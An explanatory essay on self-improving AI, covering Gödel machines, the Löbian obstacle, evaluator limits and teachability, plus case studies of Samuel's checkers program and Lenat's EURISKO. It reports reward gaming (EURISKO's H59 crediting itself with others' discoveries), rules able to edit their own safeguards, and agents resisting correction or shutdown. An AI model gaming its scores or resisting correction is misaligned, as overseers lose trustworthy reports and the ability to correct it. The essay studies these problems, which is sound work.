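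The largest assumption in these proofs is that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A program that plans to replace its search routine can rarely predict every move the new routine will make correctly, since with such a forecast it could usually play those moves already.

### Rewrites that need a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that replaces such a forecast with a mathematical proof. The machine starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary problem-solving routine, such as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which accounts for the time spent on computation, including the search for proofs.

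The searcher systematically produces pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof. It stops when it has proved a "target theorem", namely that carrying out the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code unchanged. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that these rewrites are globally optimal, because the target theorem compares each one with leaving the code as it is, and an unchanged machine keeps searching and may find something better later. Suppose a rewrite would delete the proof searcher and spend the saved time on chess, raising the expected result from 60 wins to 64. If leaving the code unchanged would give an expected 67 wins, because the machine will probably find a better rewrite within a few games, the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. The rewrites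 are optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial way of searching for proofs.

A Gödel machine is also realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. It may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to its current one.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. In some specially constructed environments, the machine never proves a target theorem and so never changes. Limited time and memory rule out other improvements. For chess, a shortage of axioms may be a bigger obstacle than these limits. Proving that a new search routine will win more games against people requires axioms about how people play, and nobody has a precise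 and reliable set. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a system built on language models, tests each rewrite instead of requiring a proof.

### Trusting a player whose moves one cannot predict

Suppose a chess program can prove things about its successor. Whatever it would have to prove, it cannot do so by checking the successor's moves one by one, because it cannot predict them.

People face the same difficulty. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, a page from an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not work out its moves in their heads, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew how Deep Blue searched through possible continuations, and could see that this was an effective way to try to win, so they had good reason to expect strong play.

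This kind of reasoning takes its name from the writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot write out the thoughts of a character much smarter than the author. A similar limit applies when an agent tries to predict its own future thoughts. Arbital describes a chess player that has a model of itself and is deciding whether to think for another minute. It cannot already know what it will conclude, or it would have no need to think. It keeps thinking only because it expects its later thoughts to be aimed at winning, and it would move at once if it expected them to be aimed at losing.

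In a formal proof, the agent must therefore make a general statement, such as "whatever move the successor makes, that move serves the goal". It cannot list specific moves, as in "the successor will play knight to f3, and this is a good move". However, in one natural formal setting, it is impossible for the agent to approve a successor in such general terms.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn, like a tile that repeats across a floor. They found an obstacle in the most straightforward version, in which a parent program acts only on proofs in a formal system T and tries to build a successor that works by the same rule.

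1. Before the parent takes any action, including building a successor, it must prove in T that the action serves its goal.
2. The successor will make a move m only after it has proved in T the statement "m serves the goal".
3. The parent cannot predict m. It must prove that every move the successor might make serves the goal.
4. The parent can prove that for any move the successor makes, T contains a proof of "m serves the goal".
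5. To get from there to the conclusion that m really does serve the goal, the parent needs the principle that such statements are true whenever T proves them.

Logicians write "T proves φ" as □φ, so the principle in the last step is □φ → φ. It looks harmless, since anybody who uses T presumably believes what T proves. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why T cannot contain it for every φ:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

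Suppose a program's proof system proves that if "resigning at once wins the game" is provable in the system, then resigning at once wins the game. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves that resigning at once wins the game. The same reasoning applies to any other statement, including 0 = 1. A system that proves, for every statement, that the statement is true if provable in the system is therefore inconsistent and proves everything, so its proof that a successor is safe is no evidence of safety.

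The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom "not φ" to T. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, which means that "not φ" contradicts T and therefore that T proves φ.

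This problem differs from the limitation that Schmidhuber described, which is that a Gödel machine misses some good rewrites because their benefits are too hard to prove. A designer might accept that limitation. Here the parent cannot approve a successor that meets exactly its own standard of proof, however competent that successor is. The obstacle does not block every rewrite. If the parent can prove that new code makes the same choices as the old code in less time, it can compare the two directly, without first proving that everything the old code would do is right.

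The parent can avoid this problem by building a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because each system is used to establish the soundness only of a weaker one.

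After ten successors the program reaches T₀ and has no weaker system to pass on, so the designer must decide at the start how many generations there will be. Each new version can also prove strictly less than the one that built it, which is odd for a process of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found methods that avoid the obstacle without this steady loss, but considered them only a partial answer to the underlying puzzle. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

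In chess, the parent can avoid the obstacle more easily because the rules are complete. A successor could search every line of play to the end and make a move only if the search shows a forced win. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that this method never mistakes a losing move for a winning one, so the parent has to trust only this procedure, not everything that T can prove. The obstacle returns if the successor may act on any proof in T, as a system for more open-ended tasks might need to do. A narrow prototype could therefore pass every test of trust in its successors because its task never required that broader trust.

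### Agents that deal in probabilities

Most practical systems do not need certainty, and 99.9 per cent confidence in a successor's conclusions might be enough. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that agents that reason probabilistically would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results of this kind. It defines one version of an agent as trusting another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity.

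Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its present situation. For a variant that chooses a whole policy at once, Demski and colleagues assume fairness, meaning that the agent's score depends only on its outward behaviour and not on how it came to behave that way. They then prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the two must score the same.

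They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that fixes every choice in a single calculation never has to trust another agent. A chess program like this would choose its reply to every possible position before the game began. Vingean reflection requires approving a player whose moves are still unknown, which this program could not do.

The other variant makes each decision separately, which can reduce its total payoff. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its other choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red is worth more when q is above two thirds, so an agent that expects itself to press red may keep doing so and earn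 $5 instead of $10.

Such an agent has a reason to change how it decides. To prove that it will not, Demski and colleagues add an assumption that rules out these traps. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They also offer versions with more detailed assumptions, but say that theorems of this kind are still a long way from yielding much practical advice. Using probability thus removes the logical contradiction, but the agent still needs some other good reason to trust itself.

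### Botworld and the method of unlimited computing power

Botworld, a toy world released in 2014 by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes an agent's program part of the world, whereas standard models keep it safely outside. Robots move around a grid, carry items, and build, inspect or destroy other robots. Each robot contains a small computer whose registers store its program. A player writes the program for a starting robot, which tries to bring valuable items home.

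Soares and Fallenstein wanted Botworld to be exact enough to run on a computer, and to give questions about self-modification definite answers. A robot in Botworld might find parts for a faster computer and build a second robot around it. It then has to decide which program to install, and whether a program that can calculate more than its own will still bring the items home. It must also consider that a hostile robot could rewrite its registers. The Löbian obstacle can be proved without Botworld, but Botworld is useful for checking whether a proposed solution makes sense for an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings.

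Much of this work starts by asking how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. Researchers at MIRI have defended this method with an example from chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that somebody was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. But he based this partly on the mistaken belief that no machine could play chess, because in chess, unlike arithmetic, no move follows necessarily from the one before.

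In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had enough time. It follows every line of play to the end and works backwards. A finished game has the value 1, 0 or −1 for a win, a draw or a loss. Before that, the value of a position s is

v(s) = the largest v(s′) if it is the program's turn, and the smallest v(s′) if it is the opponent's,

where s′ ranges over the positions that one legal move can produce. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines to examine, so no computer could ever carry this out. He therefore suggested searching only a few moves ahead, as Samuel later did for checkers.

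In this comparison, Shannon knew what a solution would look like but lacked a fast enough computer. Poe did not know what a solution would look like, so a faster machine would not have helped him. On this view, researchers who cannot say how an agent with unlimited computing power should trust its successor are in Poe's position.

Critics object that real AI systems neither search for proofs nor have unlimited computing power. Nobody derived the behaviour of a modern language model from axioms, so the Löbian obstacle may never come up in one. Everitt and colleagues defend idealised agents because perfect rationality may be the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. That is a reasonable hope for some questions, such as which goal an agent uses to judge the future. It is less convincing for the Löbian obstacle, which comes from requiring certainty, since no successful system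 has that requirement. However, limiting a reasoner's memory and time does not by itself remove the obstacle, because versions of Löb's theorem still hold.

Another weakness of the method is that an unbounded model leaves out failures of self-improvement that exist only because computing power or data is limited. With unlimited computing power, Samuel's checkers program would have needed no scoring formula, and the loophole he found in his learning rule would not have existed.

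### What an automatic evaluator can guarantee

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) examine both the unlimited and the limited case. They ask whether an automatic evaluator can reliably decide which updates to accept. Their evaluator V takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always finishes with a yes or a no. A function J, which may be impossible to compute, gives the true quality of each program. They want V to be sound, accepting only real improvements, and complete, accepting all of them.

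Their first theorem is that no evaluator can both accept every improvement and reject every useless update, if programs may run for any length of time and may contain a copy of the evaluator. The proof constructs a program that does the opposite of what the evaluator predicts. In chess terms, let p be a program that loses every game. The replacement q first runs the evaluator on the pair (p, q). If the evaluator approves q, then q resigns every game from then on, so the evaluator has accepted a useless update. If the evaluator rejects q, then q plays well, so the evaluator has rejected an improvement. A standard theorem about computation guarantees that a program like q, which can refer to its own code, exists.

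Moser and colleagues then rule out several apparent workarounds. Asking the evaluator only to pick one improvement from a list of proposals does not help, because the list can contain a program that behaves badly if picked. Randomising the evaluator does not help either. If it is right with probability at least two thirds in every case, an ordinary program can work through all its possible coin tosses and take the majority answer, and the first theorem applies to that program. Keeping the evaluator secret makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. The theorem does not cover human reviewers, because it applies only to procedures that a computer can carry out.

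These worst-case results do not show that self-improvement is impossible or that any particular evaluator is bad. The first is close to Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. An evaluator can easily have one guarantee without the other. An evaluator that rejects everything is sound, and so is a Gödel machine with true axioms. But Moser and colleagues prove that any evaluator that relies on proofs in this way must miss infinitely many real improvements.

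But if the evaluator considers at most B proposals, runs each for at most T steps, and counts only what happens within that time, it can try them all and will find an improvement whenever the list contains one. The contrary program q no longer works, because it would have to run the whole evaluation inside itself, which takes longer than the T steps it has. Moser and colleagues checked the theorems for both the limited and unlimited cases with the proof assistant Lean.

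But now the evaluator measures performance within a time limit, and repeated updates can make the measured score diverge from the program's true quality. For example, the test might be 20 chess puzzles with a limit of one second each. The original program can solve all of them but needs slightly more than a second on each, so its measured score is 0. The first update solves one puzzle instantly and gives up on another. The measured score rises to 1, while the number of puzzles the program can solve without a time limit falls to 19. The next update does the same with another pair.

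| Updates accepted | Solved within a second | Solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every update passes the test but makes the program worse at solving puzzles. This can happen without anyone cheating, and an evaluator with unlimited time would have noticed it immediately. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit. They do not determine how fast the true score could fall if the system that proposes updates adapts to that schedule.

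Games with a clock avoid this problem. If a player who takes more than a second loses, the time limit is part of the goal, and the program that answers quickly really is better. This makes chess an easy case for testing an evaluator. For most other tasks, people set a time limit because they cannot wait any longer, and a slow correct answer still has some value that the test does not measure.

### Whether a self-improver can still learn

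Limited data causes a different problem. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied programs that use a finite number of examples to change how they learn. They worry about a "utility–learning tension", in which a change raises the program's score on those examples but weakens its ability to learn anything that holds beyond them.

A program could use a single number, the advantage in pieces, to predict whether a chess position will lead to a win. It could calculate a polynomial of that number and predict a win if the result is positive. With a polynomial of degree 9, it can match any pattern of wins and losses in ten positions with different piece advantages, even a random one. A perfect score on those ten positions is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything about chess. If the program may raise the degree whenever this improves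 its score, it can reach a perfect score on any number of such positions.

Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues apply it to everything the program could become under its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that a general guarantee of learning still holds after self-modification if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, for any desired accuracy, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever their source.

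Limiting each version separately is not enough. If a program uses one fixed formula at a time, each version can label the examples in only one way. But if it may replace that formula with any other, the formulas within its reach can together fit any labelling. An auditor who inspects only the current version would not see this.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a new version only if it meets two conditions, which they call gates. It must belong to a family whose VC dimension stays under a cap set in advance. It must also reduce the error on a separate set of validation examples by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error and τ is the minimum real improvement the designer requires. If ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the old version gets 30 per cent of the validation examples wrong, the new one must get no more than 25 per cent wrong. Even if the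 old version's true error is 2 points lower than measured and the new version's is 2 points higher, the true error still falls from 28 to 27 per cent. With high probability, every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, so the process must eventually stop.

The program can reuse the same validation examples many times, as long as nobody chose the cap or the thresholds after looking at those examples. But it must not be able to change the gates. A program that gains from a looser cap has an incentive to loosen it, and anything protecting the gates would itself need protection. Wang and colleagues suggest an enforcement system outside the program, or a requirement that any change to the gates preserve the cap, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. The same problem led the LessWrong commenter to propose a rule against changing the rule.

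The guarantees assume that all examples come independently from one fixed source, so they don't cover a program that learns chess by playing against itself, because its games change as it improves. A system can still learn without the guarantees. Large neural networks often do well on new examples although they are flexible enough to memorise their training data. To prove that self-modification drives the VC dimension to infinity, Wang and colleagues assume that the program is rewarded for flexibility itself. Without that reward, the VC dimension could still grow to infinity if nothing enforces a cap.

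A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies the idea to correction by people. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe resists correction because a new goal would score badly by its current one. Wang and colleagues argue that a program could also become impossible to correct without that motive. It might gradually give less weight to human feedback because the feedback interferes with its score, and still behave well on every familiar test. They call the ability to absorb future corrections teachability, and want designers to test for it separately by giving a system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it changes.

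In their own small experiment on artificial data, they trained one classifier up to a set limit and another to more than twice that limit. Both reached about 92 per cent accuracy. When they gave both the same corrections, accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. Results varied between runs by 0.3 to 0.4 points, several times the difference between the two classifiers, so the experiment illustrates the idea but gives little evidence for it. The classifiers also did not modify themselves, since the researchers decided when each stopped training.

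## Early programs that improved themselves: checkers and EURISKO

People wrote programs that changed themselves long before anyone proved theorems about them. Two early examples still come up in discussions of AI safety. Samuel's checkers program adjusted the formula it used to judge positions. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 and developed it mostly at Stanford University. It edited the rules it used to make discoveries, including its rules for editing rules. Both men eventually prevented their program's learning from changing one part of the program.

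### How the checkers program learned

Samuel first had the program learn by memory. It stored positions that came up in play, along with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. When a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the program had in effect searched six moves ahead. By 1959 it had stored about 53,000 positions. It played the opening very well, but Samuel rated it only a better-than-average novice.

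Memory also made the program slow to finish games it was winning. Two kings almost always beat one, so in time the program would store nearly all such positions as wins. Every move then led to a winning position, and the scores did not favour the moves that would finish the game. Several early attempts at learning failed because Samuel had not allowed for this. He fixed the problem by reducing a score slightly for each move of look-ahead used to reach it, so that a quick win scored more than a slow one.

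A more ambitious version learned the scoring formula itself. Samuel listed 38 features of a position. The formula used 16 of them at a time, and the program kept the other 22 in reserve. The formula also always included the advantage in pieces, which was not one of the 38, and the program could not change how much that advantage counted.

The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when a game stopped early, the program copied Alpha's formula to Beta.

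Alpha based its revisions on a difference that Samuel called delta:

δ = (score of the current position after looking ahead) − (direct score of the position at Alpha's previous move)

A positive δ suggests that the earlier score was too low, so the features that counted in Alpha's favour should get more weight and those that counted against it should get less. A negative δ suggests the opposite, or that Alpha chose a bad move.

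Because a single δ is weak evidence, the program kept a running correlation C for each feature, which measured how often the sign of the feature's contribution matched the sign of δ:

C_new = C_old + (r − C_old)/N

Here r is 1 if the signs matched and −1 if they did not. N started at 16 and rose in steps to 256, so later moves changed C less. If a feature had a C of 0.2, a match would raise it to 0.25 at N = 16 but only to about 0.203 at N = 256.

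The program gave the feature with the highest C a fixed maximum weight and set the other weights relative to it. If the highest C was 0.6 and another feature had a C of 0.18, the ratio would lie between 3 and 4, so the first feature would weigh 2³ = 8 times as much as the second. If a feature's C became negative, the program flipped that feature's sign in the formula. After each move, the program gave a mark to the feature with the lowest C, and a feature with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list.

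### Why the learning was unstable

The program calculated both scores in δ with the formula it was meant to improve, so during most of a game only the piece-advantage term, which was fixed by hand, tied the learning to winning. The program chose the signs of all the other features, and its choices were not very stable. In the first series of tests, two features that had ranked highest in the formula later returned to the top with their signs reversed.

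The oscillation in the early version came from an error in how it calculated δ. Suppose a position scores 10, and Alpha then corrects its weights so that the same position would score 14. On the next move, looking ahead also gives 14. The new weights already match this score, but a program that still uses the old score of 10 will calculate δ = 4 and correct the weights again. Repeated corrections like this can overshoot, and later ones then push the weights back. Samuel stopped the oscillation by having the program rescore the earlier position after each correction, which makes δ zero in this example.

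New features caused another instability. After a single move, a new feature would have a correlation of 1 or −1 and could immediately become the most heavily weighted term in the formula. Samuel had the program treat each new feature as if it had already been in use for 16 moves with a correlation of zero.

The learning could also get stuck. Because the program changed its formula in small steps, it could reach one that every small change made worse, even though a very different formula would have been better. Each time Alpha lost to Beta or finished behind, it received a black mark. After three, the program set the weight of its leading feature to zero, a change that Samuel called fairly drastic and arbitrary. The program did this without diagnosing what had gone wrong, and the reset removed the feature with the strongest evidence behind it. But the reset left the piece advantage alone,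 so it could not change the goal. Samuel could also restore an earlier formula by hand.

### The first 28 games

Samuel started the first test series with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all weighted equally. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games against Beta and lost 12. The results look less orderly when the games are divided into groups of seven.

| Games | Won by Alpha | Lost by Alpha | Changes among the leading features | Quality of play |
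|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | At least 14, involving 10 features | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | At least 8, involving 5 features | Better, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8, involving 5 features | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | At least 4, involving 3 features | Close to "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha did worst in the last seven games, even though the program was playing its best checkers so far. Beta had been adopting Alpha's winning formulas, so Alpha faced a stronger opponent over time. Alpha's win rate showed only whether its latest changes beat a recent version of itself. To measure the program's progress at checkers, Samuel needed human opponents or the recorded games of masters.

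He concluded that the program learned surprisingly fast but erratically, and he identified several causes of the erratic learning. When an opponent blundered, δ became positive and Alpha credited its own formula for the gain. It also tended to credit the position just before a spectacular capture rather than the quiet moves that had made the capture possible. Finally, new features were added too often and came to dominate the formula on too little evidence.

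Samuel made the corrections for positive δ gentler, let δ build up over several moves before acting on it, and brought in a new feature every 32 moves instead of every 8. He also required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta adopted its formula. He was worried about lucky wins, and also that Alpha might gain an early lead and still win after its formula had deteriorated, in which case Beta would copy the deteriorated formula.

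In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against comparing these figures directly with the earlier ones. Beta now adopted new formulas less often, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the adoption procedure for some of the tests. A Beta that stays the same is easier to beat, so the extra wins are poor evidence that the learning had improved. The weights are better evidence, since they changed much less erratically than before.

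In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that the program's learning had soon approached a plateau, because its formula could be no better than the features people had listed for it. He still had no effective way for the program to invent its own features. Much of the progress since 1959 came from his own work on the search. One technique, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, could under ideal conditions reduce more than 1,000 hours of computing to about five minutes. In 1965 the program lost all four of its games by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, but drew a hurried game with him in person.

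### The dispute between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, noted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. On this basis, he warned that learning machines escape the "completely effective control" of the people who make them.

Part of Wiener's argument was about speed. A switch that stops the machine can prevent a disaster only if people know when to use it, and a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared this to a disease in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the position of the limbs, so the patient falls over.

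He also warned about the purposes people give to machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. No country could fight enough nuclear wars to train a machine to decide when to launch missiles, so the machine would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win under that scoring and destroy the country.

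Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In an abridged passage reproduced by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from an occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

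Samuel's results support Wiener on prediction. Samuel did not know which features would carry the most weight in the formula, and he discovered that the procedure oscillated only by running it. He kept control in other respects. He could stop the program, print out its formula, switch off the learning for a test or go back to an earlier version, and learning could not change the sign of the piece advantage. Checkers did not test Wiener's argument about speed, because the program usually took about 30 seconds per move and a bad formula could at worst lose a game.

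Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about purposes than the tone of their exchange suggests. Wiener's bottle factory does exactly what its owner programmed it to do, so his example doesn't require a machine with a will of its own. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" could include those of Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown because its programmer told it to win. A programmer's instructions can therefore lead to intentions the programmer would not approve of. Samuel had found an example himself, when the formula in his checkers program could match its own predictions perfectly by counting the squares on the board.

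In *God and Golem, Inc.*, completed in 1963, Wiener addressed the objection that a programmer builds in everything the machine does. He accepted this in one sense, but argued that the programmer need not have foreseen all the habits the machine would acquire. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener reasoned, he should have beaten his checkers program easily, yet it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was not an expert player at first, and was able to win again after a little more instruction and practice.

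Samuel had not changed his mind by March 1981, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani his comments on an older essay by Wiener. Samuel (1981) praised the essay as level-headed, but called Wiener's later views an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. In a draft, he accused those who shared Wiener's later views of "flaying the computer for man's failings". In July 1981, Lenat won a national wargame tournament with a fleet that a self-modifying program had helped him design.

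### Rules that edit rules

EURISKO grew out of an earlier program, AM, which Lenat had written for his doctoral thesis. AM explored elementary mathematics. It represented each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering the code. The code for "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives "list of lists", which also makes sense. AM had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to alter and judging the results, but it could not discover new ones. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of its alterations produced anything useful.

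Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes his attempt to get past this limit. The program stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, as records with named slots, so a heuristic that worked on concepts could also work on other heuristics or on itself.

For years the results were terrible. The heuristics were long pieces of Lisp code, some more than a page, and almost any change damaged them. Lenat gradually divided them into many more slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Each slot had a known purpose, so a change to one was much more likely to produce a rule that made sense.

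EURISKO gave each record a score from 0 to 1,000, called its Worth. The record for the energy gun, a futuristic weapon, had two scores. The first measured how useful the guns were on a ship, which depended on the rules of the battle simulation. It fell from 500 to 100 because EURISKO found in dozens of simulated battles that enough armour made a ship immune to the guns. The second measured how useful the record was to EURISKO itself, based on the program's own bookkeeping, such as how much computing time the record had wasted and how often changes to it had proved useful. It fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO tried and failed to find good analogies with other weapons.

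Lenat gives an example of one heuristic editing another. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another rule recommended trying to generalise any heuristic that had. H12 began with a quick check of whether it might be relevant, which tested several conditions joined by "and". EURISKO generalised H12 by replacing "and" with "or". The new version passed the check much more often but was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever changing the main connective in a slot. Most of these rules were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. One rule and a variant of another survived.

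EURISKO could also edit some of its own Lisp code. It once tried a faster way to test whether two things are equal, which exposed a small bug in the version of Lisp it ran on. After it worked out the concept of a Lisp "atom", a basic item of data, it could overwrite data attached to atoms and wreck the environment it ran in, which Lenat found hard to prevent. EURISKO improved many of its rules, and Lenat hoped it would also improve the main control loop that ran them. He represented the loop in a form it could edit, but every edit caused bugs.

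### The Traveller fleets

The tournament used the rules of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a science-fiction wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. The rules filled more than 100 pages, and fleet design decided most battles. Lenat added 146 concepts from the game to EURISKO. The program then simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into design rules. It tested these rules on past battles and used them to design new fleets.

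Most players brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had concluded from their computer model that this was the best kind of fleet, and Lenat had started EURISKO with a similar one. EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange it lost 15 ships and destroyed 5 of the enemy's 20. After four more exchanges the enemy had no ships left. Lenat's fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

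Some of EURISKO's best ideas exploited flaws in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Its fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. Lenat's opponent in the final surrendered without firing a shot after Lenat pointed out that, if he were losing, he could leave this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and effectively start the battle again.

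The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast ships that had no armour. One of its general rules, that the right design is usually nearly but not quite extreme, had carried over. Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game more than insights into naval warfare, and that this was fine because he wanted to win the tournament. A designer of real warships using the same simulation would have received the same designs, and their reliance on loopholes would have been a problem.

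Lenat also took part in the search. EURISKO used about 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he considered wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

### H59 and the protected layer

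One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see at first what was so good about it. They watched it run and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

A record of valuable discoveries raised a heuristic's Worth, so H59 gained from work it had not done. EURISKO also preferred rules with higher Worth, other things being equal, which would have given H59 more chances to run. None of this required a model of Lenat or of the scoring system. The search only had to produce, once, a rule that wrote in the list of discoverers, and the scoring then raised that rule's Worth. H59 was a real case of the failure in the invented chess example, where Program B could raise its score by editing its record of wins.

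Lenat reported that this kind of trick was particularly hard to prevent. EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could also change any safeguard he added there. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This ended the regress of rules that protect other rules, but EURISKO could no longer improve the protected code. Lenat did not list what this code contained or describe any attempt to test it, so H59 is stronger evidence that the problem existed than that his solution worked.

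Another heuristic was to delete all heuristics made by the machine because they were terrible. The machine had made this one too, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first. Lenat called this lucky, since the rule could otherwise have destroyed a great deal of useful work.

### What other people could check

By 1983 Lenat openly acknowledged that AM's success looked much more like a fluke than it had at first. AM had been searching among short Lisp programs. Many common mathematical ideas take very little code in Lisp, so random changes to these programs often produced other useful ideas. This is a reason not to expect the same success in other fields, and Lenat's early failures with heuristics support this.

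Other researchers had trouble judging AM. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that its performance was impressive but its techniques were too obscure to build on easily. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* puts part of the blame on Lenat's thesis, which described the program in informal pseudocode and so led some critics to misunderstand it. Lenat replied in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. At MIT, Kenneth Haase wrote Cyrano, a new version of EURISKO that made the steps in forming a concept more explicit. Because Cyrano was a redesign, it could not be used to confirm what had happened in the original program.

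For decades almost nobody could consult the original either. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat kept EURISKO's code private and later said he had no copy of either program. In November 2023, White_Flame remarked in an online chat that Lenat had said in his thesis where to find AM on a university computer and had encouraged readers to download it. The remark led to a search of public archives, which turned up code for both programs. The AM files come from an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, and white-flame has published them as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. Stanford's library also holds a printout, catalogued as Lenat (1975), *AM coding in Interlisp*.

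EURISKO now runs again on a modern revival of the Lisp system it was written for, and Seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for loading it. Anyone can therefore read how its rules and scores work without relying on Lenat's summary. Repeating the tournament result would be harder. White_Flame's title has a question mark after "Traveller", and even a complete copy of the program would not include Lenat's decisions each morning about which heuristics to keep.

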